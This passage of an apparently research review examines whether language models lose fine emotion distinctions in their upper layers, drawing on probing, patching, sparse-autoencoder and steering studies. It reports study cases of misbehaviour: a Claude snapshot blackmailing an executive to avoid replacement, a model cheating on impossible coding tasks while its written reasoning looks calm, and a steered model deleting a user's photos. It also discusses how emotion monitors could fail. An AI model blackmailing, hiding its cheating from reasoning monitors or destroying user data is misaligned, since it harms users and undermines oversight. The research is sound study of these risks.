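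The upper layers could make emotions harder to decode by cancelling the part of the hidden state that carries the emotion. They could also add large differences between texts based on their next tokens, which would act as noise for an emotion probe. Noise that shrinks the sensitivity index d′ by the same factor for every pair of emotions can look just like compression in raw accuracy, because coarse accuracy starts so close to its ceiling that it falls less.

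Such noise does less harm if it lies along directions that carry no information about emotion, because a linear probe trained on enough texts learns to ignore those directions. The upper layers can therefore hold a lot of information about the next token without lowering the probe's score.

Preparing the next word could also cause a loss that really is selective. Whether a reply begins with "congratulations" or "sorry" depends on valence, and fewer words depend on the difference between fear and nervousness. If the upper layers kept only the information needed to predict the next token, they might keep valence and drop the finer distinctions. The compression claim would then be true at that position, with word prediction as the cause. It would still be unclear whether categories unrelated to emotion lose detail in the same way.

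### Signs that the upper layers turn to prediction

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, although changing the first layer ruined their predictions. Based on these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues hypothesise that a model works in four stages. It first combines tokens into words and names, then builds up features of the text. From about halfway, it converts those features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers narrow the choice among them.

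Some of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's output step directly to an intermediate hidden state, skipping the remaining layers. These early predictions moved little toward the model's final prediction in the first half of the network and converged on it in the second half. Lad and colleagues also classified neurons by their effect on token scores. "Prediction neurons", which strongly raise the scores of certain tokens, appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through the network. "Suppression neurons", which strongly lower the scores of certain tokens, outnumber them in the last few layers.

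Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons may delete features built by earlier layers, rule out unsuitable tokens, or adjust the model's confidence. Deleting features could be the cancelling mechanism that the rival account requires, but they did not test whether any feature became harder to decode where suppression neurons are common.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear map that corrects the hidden state before the output step. With this correction, the model's eventual next token was already the top candidate at about 20% of positions near the bottom of the network, where the logit lens almost never finds it. Preparation for the next word therefore starts early, in a form that the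 output step cannot yet decode.

Lombardo and colleagues divide the network into three phases based on how these maps change with depth. The phases cover about 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers. In the last phase, large updates along a few directions put the winning token into the form that the output step uses. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a separate three-stage proposal by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, in which the later layers also refine the next-token prediction. According to *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), the probabilities of upcoming words change sharply between the last two hidden states in GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

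The timing fits only some of the emotion results. If the last phase caused the loss, accuracy should start to fall in roughly the top fifth of the network. This matches Mistral-7B, whose emotions were most separable at a depth of 0.84. But the peak came at 0.48 in Gemma-2-9B, and the decline began after about 0.6 in Bollepally and colleagues' Llama model. Only the broader version of the account, in which the conversion into tokens starts halfway up the network, can explain such early declines. That version is harder to refute because it is compatible with a decline that begins almost anywhere in the upper half.

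Lombardo and colleagues also found that the last phase takes up nearly the same number of layers in shallow and deep models. If emotion accuracy falls because the upper layers are preparing the next word, the fall should begin a fixed number of layers from the top, rather than at a fixed fraction of the depth. This can be tested with existing methods in a family of models with different depths.

### Does other information fade too?

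If preparing the next word makes specific emotions harder to distinguish in the upper layers, it should affect other kinds of labels too, and performance on many of them does peak before the last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) scored every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including classifying, clustering and ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%.

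The advantage is much smaller in newer models when researchers use only trained classifiers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) trained logistic probes on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages, averaging over the tokens of each text. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column uses the normalised copy of the hidden state that the feed-forward step takes as input.

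| Model | Last layer | Depth 0.6 | Depth 0.6, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama3-1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama3-3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma3-1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

Eight of the nine models did better at depth 0.6 than at the last layer, but the average gain was only half a point. Choosing the best layer for each model raised the gain to about one point. Many of the drops in emotion accuracy in the late layers are between one and three points, so emotion may lose little more than other labels do. The larger differences that Skean and colleagues found may come partly from tasks such as clustering, which depend directly on distances, whereas a trained classifier can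 compensate for changes in geometry.

The last column shows why such small differences are hard to interpret. The normalised state scored 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than the ordinary one at the same depth, although the two differ only in scale and by a single feed-forward step. The normalised state probably contains almost the same information in a form that suits the probe better. A late dip of a point or two could likewise reflect the form of the hidden state rather than a loss of information.

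#### Dimensions peak early, but sentiment stays

Studies of dimensionality also find a turning point before the upper layers. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured the intrinsic dimension of hidden states in five models, each with 32 layers. This is the number of independent directions in which one can move locally without leaving the cloud of points, even if the cloud is curved. It can be estimated from the distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power d, so the distance to the 2k-th nearest neighbour exceeds the distance to the k-th by a factor of about

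2^(1/d)

The factor is 2 on a line and only 1.07 in ten dimensions.

Cheng and colleagues used the last tokens of 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts. In four of the models, the dimension rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen back by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from layer 17 to layer 23. The peak disappeared when they shuffled the words, so it depends on meaningful text.

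Probes' accuracy at detecting sentiment in film reviews and toxicity in comments levelled off during the peak and stayed high afterwards, even as the number of dimensions fell. Tests of grammar and coherence mostly showed the same pattern. If fewer dimensions meant less information, accuracy should have dropped. This counts against the crudest version of the rival account, in which the upper layers erode everything. However, the sentiment and toxicity probes only had to tell two classes apart, so the result doesn't show whether finer distinctions survive.

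Probes for one surface feature, which words a passage contains, got much worse in the early layers, then improved again in the layers after the peak. Cheng and colleagues attribute this recovery to the model preparing its output. If emotion words follow the same pattern, the loss of word identity cannot explain a late drop in emotion accuracy at the last token. It might still explain a late drop when averaging over all tokens, which this experiment did not examine.

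#### Labels that the next word does not need

In models that reason in writing before they answer, the next token and the final answer usually differ. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) uses probes to predict the final answer from hidden states during the reasoning. The probes worked best between the middle and the last layer, and the main analyses use a depth of 0.75, which is layer 48 of 64 in one model and layer 21 of 28 in another. Probe accuracy can therefore decline in the late layers even when the label has nothing to do with emotion. Intermediate layers are also the best at predicting people's brain activity as they process language, although Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, give initial evidence that this reflects how models compose meaning more than how they predict words.

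Skean and colleagues compared five image models with different training tasks. In the four that do not predict images piece by piece, accuracy rose through to the last layer, but AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image from the previous ones, was most accurate in its middle layers. They conclude that this sequential training causes the mid-network peak.

One sequential model is weak evidence for that conclusion, and Odonnat and colleagues found exceptions among 15 image models. Intermediate layers sometimes did best even in models trained on other tasks, especially on images unlike the training data, such as simple line drawings. In a more controlled experiment, they probed a model before and after training it further on new images. When the new images were very different from its original training images, middle layers did best before the further training, but afterwards accuracy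 rose steadily toward the last layer. The last layers may therefore specialise in whatever task a model has learned, including next-word prediction.

### Texts that drift toward the model's answer

When a prompt asks for an emotion, the next word is an emotion label, and the model's label can differ from the human one. Choi and Weber examined these disagreements in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each misclassified comment, they used the probe that separates the human label from the model's answer to measure which side of its boundary the hidden state was on. In early layers, the states were slightly closer to the human label. They moved toward the model's answer with depth, and in late layers they were slightly closer to it than to the human label.

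This drift can lower a probe's accuracy without any merging of categories. In an invented example, people label 100 comments as nervousness, and the model will answer "nervousness" for 60 of them and "fear" for 40. A probe trained on the human labels might get these numbers right:

| The model's answer | Comments | Right in a middle layer | Right in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nervousness | 60 | 54 | 57 |
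| fear | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 69 |

Accuracy falls by 13 points, although the comments that the model classifies as nervous have become easier to recognise. The representations of the other 40 now lie among those of the fearful comments, so retraining the probe at the last layer would not recover them. If the model mostly mistakes an emotion for a similar one, the new errors also stay within the right coarse group. The drift can then satisfy all three parts of the compression claim even though the model separates fear from nervousness more sharply than before.

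However, the drift cannot explain the late dip in Choi and Weber's curve, because they calculated it only from comments that the model labeled correctly. It also doesn't apply to Zhang and Zhong's layer-by-layer curves, because their prompts did not ask for an emotion and the model had no label to move toward. It could contribute to the falls that Maheswaran and Desarkar measured after a question about the emotion. They could check this by plotting separate curves for texts that the model answered correctly and incorrectly. Averaging over tokens would be better than using the final position, where correct answers stay separable in the last layer by construction.

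The size of the effect is also uncertain. Choi and Weber describe the late states as only slightly closer to the model's answer. Using distances from the boundaries, they correctly predicted whether an answer was right 77.6% of the time in Gemma, but always predicting the more common outcome would have worked 69.4% of the time. In Mistral the figures were 85.7% and 82.2%.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

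If the late loss comes from preparing the next word, it should depend on what that word requires. A process specific to emotion should behave differently in three tests:

| Test | General preparation for the next word | A process specific to emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchies such as spaniel, dog, animal | fine labels show the same late loss | fine labels show no such loss |
| Earlier token positions | fine emotion remains readable | fine emotion fades there too |
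| A prompt that asks for the fine label | the distinction survives to the last layer | the distinction still fades |

None of the studies discussed here reports the first test. It would use texts that describe a spaniel, a terrier or a cat without naming the animal, and measure d′ between spaniel and terrier, and between dog and cat, at every layer. The two breeds should start out about as hard to separate as fear and nervousness. If they were much easier to separate, they could lose as much d′ as the two emotions without a visible drop in accuracy.

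Existing benchmarks could provide a rougher test. Two of the datasets Skean and colleagues use, MTOP and MASSIVE, contain requests to voice assistants with both broad labels (such as alarms) and specific ones (such as deleting an alarm). Plotting the scores for each type of label separately by layer would show whether scores for specific labels fall more near the top, but the published layer scores are averages over all 32 tasks.

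The prediction about earlier positions needs refining. A language model predicts the next token at every position, and after the last layer no attention step can read the earlier hidden states, so they affect only the predictions at their own positions. We should therefore expect some late loss at those positions too. If the upper layers are preparing the next word, specific emotions should stay readable there wherever that word depends on them, as after "I feel", and fade elsewhere. These studies do not report that comparison. Choi and Weber, and also Bollepally and colleagues, found falls in averages over many tokens, which are compatible with either account.

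Zhang and Zhong tested later positions by having two chat models write replies of up to 512 tokens and training a probe to identify the emotion of the user's original message from hidden states in the reply. The emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded fastest. Much of that signal may come from the reply itself, since a soothing answer suggests that the user was upset. The experiment also used only seven classes, so it cannot show whether a distinction as fine as fear versus nervousness lasts that long.

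The results of the prompt test are partial and mixed. Maheswaran and Desarkar's short question kept accuracy high at the last layer, as the general account predicts, but their longer instruction did not. Their six emotions were also fairly distinct. Choi and Weber's prompt asked for one of 28 fine labels, and their curves still dipped, which seems to favour a process specific to emotion. But Choi and Weber averaged over all tokens, and the general account predicts that the label survives only at the position where the model is about to write it.

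A cleaner test would give a model the same fearful and nervous comments with three different questions: which specific emotion the writer feels, whether the feeling is pleasant, and what the comment is about. If the upper layers are just preparing the next word, the difference between fear and nervousness at the final position should last to the top layer only after the question about the specific emotion, and valence should fade after the question about the topic. If the upper layers compress emotions into broad groups, valence should remain even after the topic question.

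## Do the fine distinctions still affect what the model writes?

Specific emotions still affect what language models write, beyond what a division into pleasant and unpleasant would produce. A probe cannot establish this, because information that a probe can read may have no influence on the model's next word. If h is the final hidden state after normalisation, and u₁ and u₂ are the output weights for the words "afraid" and "nervous", the model's preference for "afraid" is

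(u₁ − u₂)·h

A probe can use any direction in h. If fearful and nervous texts differ only along a direction at right angles to u₁ − u₂, the probe can separate them perfectly, but the difference has no effect on the choice between the two words. Lower in the network, a probe may also rely on a direction that later layers don't respond to. Iyer and colleagues note that neither their probes nor their clusters show that a model uses a distinction when it generates text. Showing this requires evidence from the output itself, or an experiment that changes the hidden states and measures the effect on the output.

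### What the models answer

Iyer and colleagues asked their seven models to name the emotion in each GoEmotions comment, once with a list of all 28 labels and once with the four sentiment classes. They also converted the 28-label answers into sentiment classes afterwards. These are the macro F1 scores for the six larger models:

| Model | 28 labels | 4 classes, asked directly | 4 classes, converted from the 28-label answers |
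|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | .225 | .357 | .376 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .242 | .351 | .438 |
| Gemma-2-2B | .208 | .410 | .488 |
| Gemma-2-9B | .250 | .413 | .440 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | .245 | .433 | .398 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .289 | .409 | .433 |

The converted answers in the last column usually did at least as well as the direct ones, so the first two columns give little evidence that the models represent sentiment well and specific emotions poorly. Coarse scores are higher mainly because confusions within a class don't count as errors, which would raise the scores whether or not the hidden states were coarse.

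The 28-label scores are also higher than models could reach by distinguishing only the sentiment classes. Suppose a model identified every comment's class correctly but picked the emotion within that class at random. For each label, precision would equal the label's share of its class (q), and recall would equal the share of picks that go to that label (p). F1 is at most the average of p and q. These averages add up to 1 within each class and 4 across the four classes, so macro F1 could not exceed 4/28, or .143, except by chance. All six models scored higher, even though their class predictions were far from perfect.

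Splitting the positive, negative and ambiguous classes by arousal and keeping neutral whole gives seven groups. Distinguishing these groups perfectly, but not the emotions within them, would raise the ceiling to a macro F1 of 7/28, or .250. Only Qwen2.5-7B clearly exceeds that. Every model's answers therefore reflect more than valence, but only Qwen2.5-7B's clearly rule out a representation limited to valence and arousal.

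Answers can also understate what the hidden states contain. Probes scored .11 to .18 higher on the 28 labels than the same models' answers did. Part of that gap arose because the probes learned the raters' habits from thousands of labeled comments, while the models saw no examples. The gap was larger in Llama-3.2-1B, where the probe scored .376 and the answers .055. Without the list of labels, almost half of this model's answers matched no label. For example, it answered "Positive Emotional State" to a comment that raters had labeled as love. In the larger models, supplying the list raised accuracy substantially but hardly changed how well clusters in the hidden states matched the labels. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the expected word.

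#### Emotion trees in next-word probabilities

Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, looked for coarse and fine structure in the output probabilities. They gave language models 5,000 short situations, each followed by "The emotion in this sentence is", and recorded the probability of each of 135 emotion words as the next word. For every pair of words a and b, they multiplied the two probabilities in each situation and added up the products to get C(a,b). They counted a as a specific form of b if

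C(a,b) / Σᵢ C(a,i) > t and C(a,b) / Σᵢ C(i,b) < C(a,b) / Σᵢ C(a,i)

where t is a threshold. Optimism counts as a form of joy, for example, if "joy" is usually likely when "optimism" is, but "optimism" is less often likely when "joy" is. GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree. In Llama 3.1, the trees grew larger and deeper from the model with 8 billion parameters to those with 70 and 405 billion, and their branches resembled the groups that psychologists use.

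A tree of this kind could also come from a model that cannot tell optimism from joy and divides its probability between them, so a second experiment is more informative. For each of the 135 words, Okawa and colleagues used 20 scenarios that did not contain the word itself. The largest Llama model gave the exact word for 15.2% of the scenarios and a word from the right one of six groups (love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear) for 87.1%. Since every word had the same number of scenarios, a model that knew only the group could have named the exact word at most 6/135, or 4.4%, of the time. The model's output therefore distinguishes emotions within the groups, although imperfectly. Many of the words are close synonyms, so some of the wrong answers were probably reasonable.

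### Reading emotion vectors as words

These answers show what remains at the output, but not whether the middle layers contained more. Hollowell followed specific emotions through Gemma-2-27B with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the emotion vectors at each layer. This scores each of the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. If the vector for "afraid" carries that specific concept in a form the output step can use, the word "afraid" should rank high.

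The median rank of an emotion's own word was as follows, counting layers from 0:

| Layer | Depth | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.48 | about 20,200 |
| 22 | 0.50 | about 23,700 |
| 23 | 0.52 | about 5,400 |
| 24 | 0.54 | about 3,900 |

The vectors were also unreadable in this sense in all the earlier layers. At layer 31 (depth 0.70), the tokens that the "nervous" vector promotes most are forms of "anxiety" and "nervousness", while those for "afraid" are "panic" and "paranoia". Hollowell found that word lists from a later layer were visibly even cleaner. In this model, the names of specific emotions become easier to recover in the upper half of the network, whereas they should become harder to recover if those layers were erasing the emotions.

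This evidence has several weaknesses. The logit lens works poorly in layers far from the output, so an unreadable vector in a lower layer may contain the same information in another form. The rank also compares each emotion word with the whole vocabulary instead of with words for similar emotions. If "afraid" and "nervous" both rise from about 20,000th to 4,000th place for both emotions' vectors, the words are more legible but the vectors are no easier to tell apart. Ranking each emotion's word among the 171 emotion words would be a better test. The vectors are also averages over many stories, so their ranks are weak evidence about single texts.

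### Moving and removing emotions inside a model

Activation patching can show whether a hidden state determines the answer. Tak and colleagues took the last-token hidden states from a text for which a model named one emotion and copied them into the model's run on a text about another emotion. They replaced five neighbouring layers at a time and checked whether the answer became the first text's emotion. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching early layers had no effect. From about layer 10 (depth 0.63), patching usually transferred the emotion.

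Copying the hidden state near the top unsurprisingly worked, since the final hidden state carries the original answer with it. Copying only what the attention steps add is a more informative test, and it worked only at layers 9 to 11. Copying the output of the feed-forward steps worked in slightly later layers. Tak and colleagues conclude that attention in a few middle layers gathers the emotion from the text and writes it at the last token. In a control task with similar syntax but no emotion, the final layers were the most important instead.

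Tak and colleagues' patches transferred a specific emotion out of 13, which is a finer distinction than valence or arousal. Keeman's patches transferred only whether a text was emotional. However, Tak and colleagues used only texts whose emotion the model had named correctly, and they did not report success separately for pairs of similar emotions, so a high average could hide failures on those pairs.

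#### Features in the final layers

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, place the specific emotions later in the network. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a hidden state as a sum of a few active features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature comes with a short description of the texts that activate it. They recorded the features at the last token of a prompt asking for one of six emotions, and sorted them into syntax, general concepts and emotion. In Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, syntax features appeared first, then concepts, then emotions. They suggest that probes in middle layers succeed largely by detecting concepts associated with an emotion. A probe might detect a funeral in a layer before sadness features appear.

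Shu and colleagues tested whether the model uses these features by switching off the ones specific to an emotion. In Gemma-2-9B, switching them off in the earliest layers that had them changed fewer than 20% of the answers, while switching them off in the final layers changed about 80%. The model was therefore still using specific emotions near the top. Later layers can rebuild a feature that is switched off early, but little computation remains to rebuild one that is switched off late, so the increase does not mean that the final layers contain four times as much information about emotion.

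Some emotions' features were more distinct than others. When Shu and colleagues copied disgust features into other texts, the models often changed their answer to anger instead of disgust. Average F1 across seven models was .42 for disgust, compared with at least .73 for fear, joy and sadness. They then trained one multiplier for each selected feature, about 251 per model, without changing the model's weights. F1 for disgust rose to .68, and the average over all six emotions rose from .60 to .70.

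A multiplier can only strengthen or weaken a feature that is already active, so the hidden states must already have contained information about disgust that the models were not fully using. Some of the gain, though, may come from correcting a general tendency to answer "anger". After Shu and colleagues removed texts with telltale words and balanced the labels, the multipliers still raised the average from .54 to .65. A model can therefore score low on a specific emotion because it makes weak use of the information, not only because the information was lost. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2025) describes similar causal tests on emotion in generated text, done by disabling or strengthening particular neurons and attention heads.

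### Similar emotions can have different effects

Steering adds a vector to the model's hidden states while it writes. If only valence and arousal influenced the output, vectors for two unpleasant, high-arousal emotions should have similar effects. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study by Sofroniew and colleagues, describes steering experiments in which such vectors had different effects.

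In one test, an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of cases. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Weakening the "nervous" vector also raised the rate, even though desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant and high in arousal. A moderate dose of the "angry" vector increased blackmail too, but at a high dose the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

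Anthropic's summary does not give the layer at which Sofroniew and colleagues added the vectors, but computation after that layer responded to differences between specific emotions. Researchers choose the strength of the vectors, so steering does not show that equally large differences arise when the model reads ordinary text.

#### Pain, sadness and fear

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, averaged the hidden states for sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, then subtracted the average for control sentences, which included fear and other negative emotions. In 25 models, the resulting pain direction was nearly at right angles to the directions for fear (average cosine similarity 0.12) and negative emotion (0.21).

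Much of that separation comes from the method, because subtracting the controls removes what pain shares with them and leaves the rest in the pain direction. When Tagliabue and colleagues used neutral sentences as the baseline for every direction, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77, so pain shares a large component with other negative states.

The remaining part had effects of its own. Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B to stop denying that it has feelings, then asked it to press one of two buttons while they added a vector after layer 38 of 64, counting from 0 (depth 0.61). The vectors for pain, sadness and fear had equal lengths. The table shows how often the model chose the destructive button:

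| Choice | No vector | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

Sadness and pain look alike in the first row and very different in the second. Testing only the first choice might have suggested that the model treats them as the same state. In a separate check, on 52% of prompts, the steered model named the harmful button both when asked which was better and when asked which was worse, so its choices do not show that it wanted to cause harm.

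*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) repeated the comparison between the photos and the lamp without fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photos in 80% of trials with the pain vector and 29% with the sadness vector. But when Ferrara added the pain vector during neutral tasks and then asked the model what had changed, it never named pain in 2,880 trials.

The information was still present in the last layer when Llama-3.1-8B began its answer. Ferrara added vectors after layer 16 of 32 and trained a probe on the last layer, at the position where the report begins. The probe distinguished seven conditions, including pain, sadness, fear and no vector, with 99.5% balanced accuracy. But the pain vector barely changed the probability of the answer "pain", whereas a joy vector made "joy" about three times as likely and an ocean vector made "ocean" about nine times as likely. Some of those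 increases came from the wording of the model's own earlier answers. After Ferrara trained a small set of added weights on 80 tasks, Llama reported the correct condition in all 40 new tasks.

The difference between pain and sadness could therefore be read near the top of these models and affected a choice they made, but the models did not report it in words without training. Similarly, a model that calls a nervous comment "fearful" may still represent nervousness and fear separately. Researchers inserted the vectors in these experiments, however, so the results show what can happen to a fine distinction, not how often it happens with emotions that a model infers from text.

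### What a monitor could miss

Anthropic proposes monitoring emotion vectors during training and use, because a spike in desperation or panic could signal harmful behaviour even when the text gives no sign of it. In coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, steering with the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

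If late-layer compression were real, a monitor that read only an upper layer would still detect that a state was unpleasant, but would often confuse desperation with nervousness. This matters because strengthening one and weakening the other both increased blackmail. Suppose scores for the two states follow bell curves of equal width, and the monitor's threshold catches 95% of desperate states. These are the results if the sensitivity index d′ between the two states falls from 3 in a middle layer to 1 in the last:

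| | d′ = 3 | d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous states that trigger a false alarm | 9% | 74% |
| Desperate states caught if false alarms must stay at 9% | 95% | 36% |

A test that compared desperate states only with calm ones could miss this failure. Developers should measure d′ at every layer for the pairs of emotions the monitor has to separate, using the kinds of conversation and the token positions it will be used on. They should choose the layer using one set of conversations and check it on another.

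They also need to rebuild the emotion vector at each layer, because a vector can respond to different things at different depths. Ferrara measured how strongly the pain direction responded to the same insults and threats when they targeted the assistant, a coworker or the user. In Qwen2.5-32B, threats against the assistant produced the strongest response in 15 of 64 layers, most of them between layers 8 and 19. At the last layer of all three tested models, threats against other people produced a stronger response than threats against the assistant. A monitor for distress about the model's own treatment could therefore fail at a layer where the direction still separates painful sentences from neutral ones.

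The best layer for reading an emotion may be a poor place to test its influence. Tagliabue and colleagues extracted their pain vector from the layer where it separated the sentences best, which in Qwen2.5-32B was layer 61 of 64. They argue that steering has no effect there because the vector is too small, at about a tenth of the hidden state's length. They therefore steered at an earlier layer, where the ratio was about 0.6. Developers can also read the emotion at a late layer and use an earlier one to check whether it influences behaviour.

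Reading several layers reduces the risk of relying on a poorly chosen one. Venkatesh found that bad news affected the output most through early layers and good news through middle to late layers, so one layer may not suit both. A monitor that reads a middle and an upper layer could also flag cases where the two readings show different emotions with the same valence.

The choice of token also matters. When Hollowell ran 171 emotion vectors from layer 31 over ordinary documents, 53% of them responded most strongly to a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". The top-20 passage lists for 16 kinds of fear had 320 entries in total but only 72 distinct peaks. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20. The vectors' strongest responses are therefore a poor guide to which kind of fear a passage expresses, even at a layer where their average geometry is clear.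 Averaging scores over a whole passage should reduce the influence of stray tokens, but developers would still have to test whether the averages separate one kind of fear from another.
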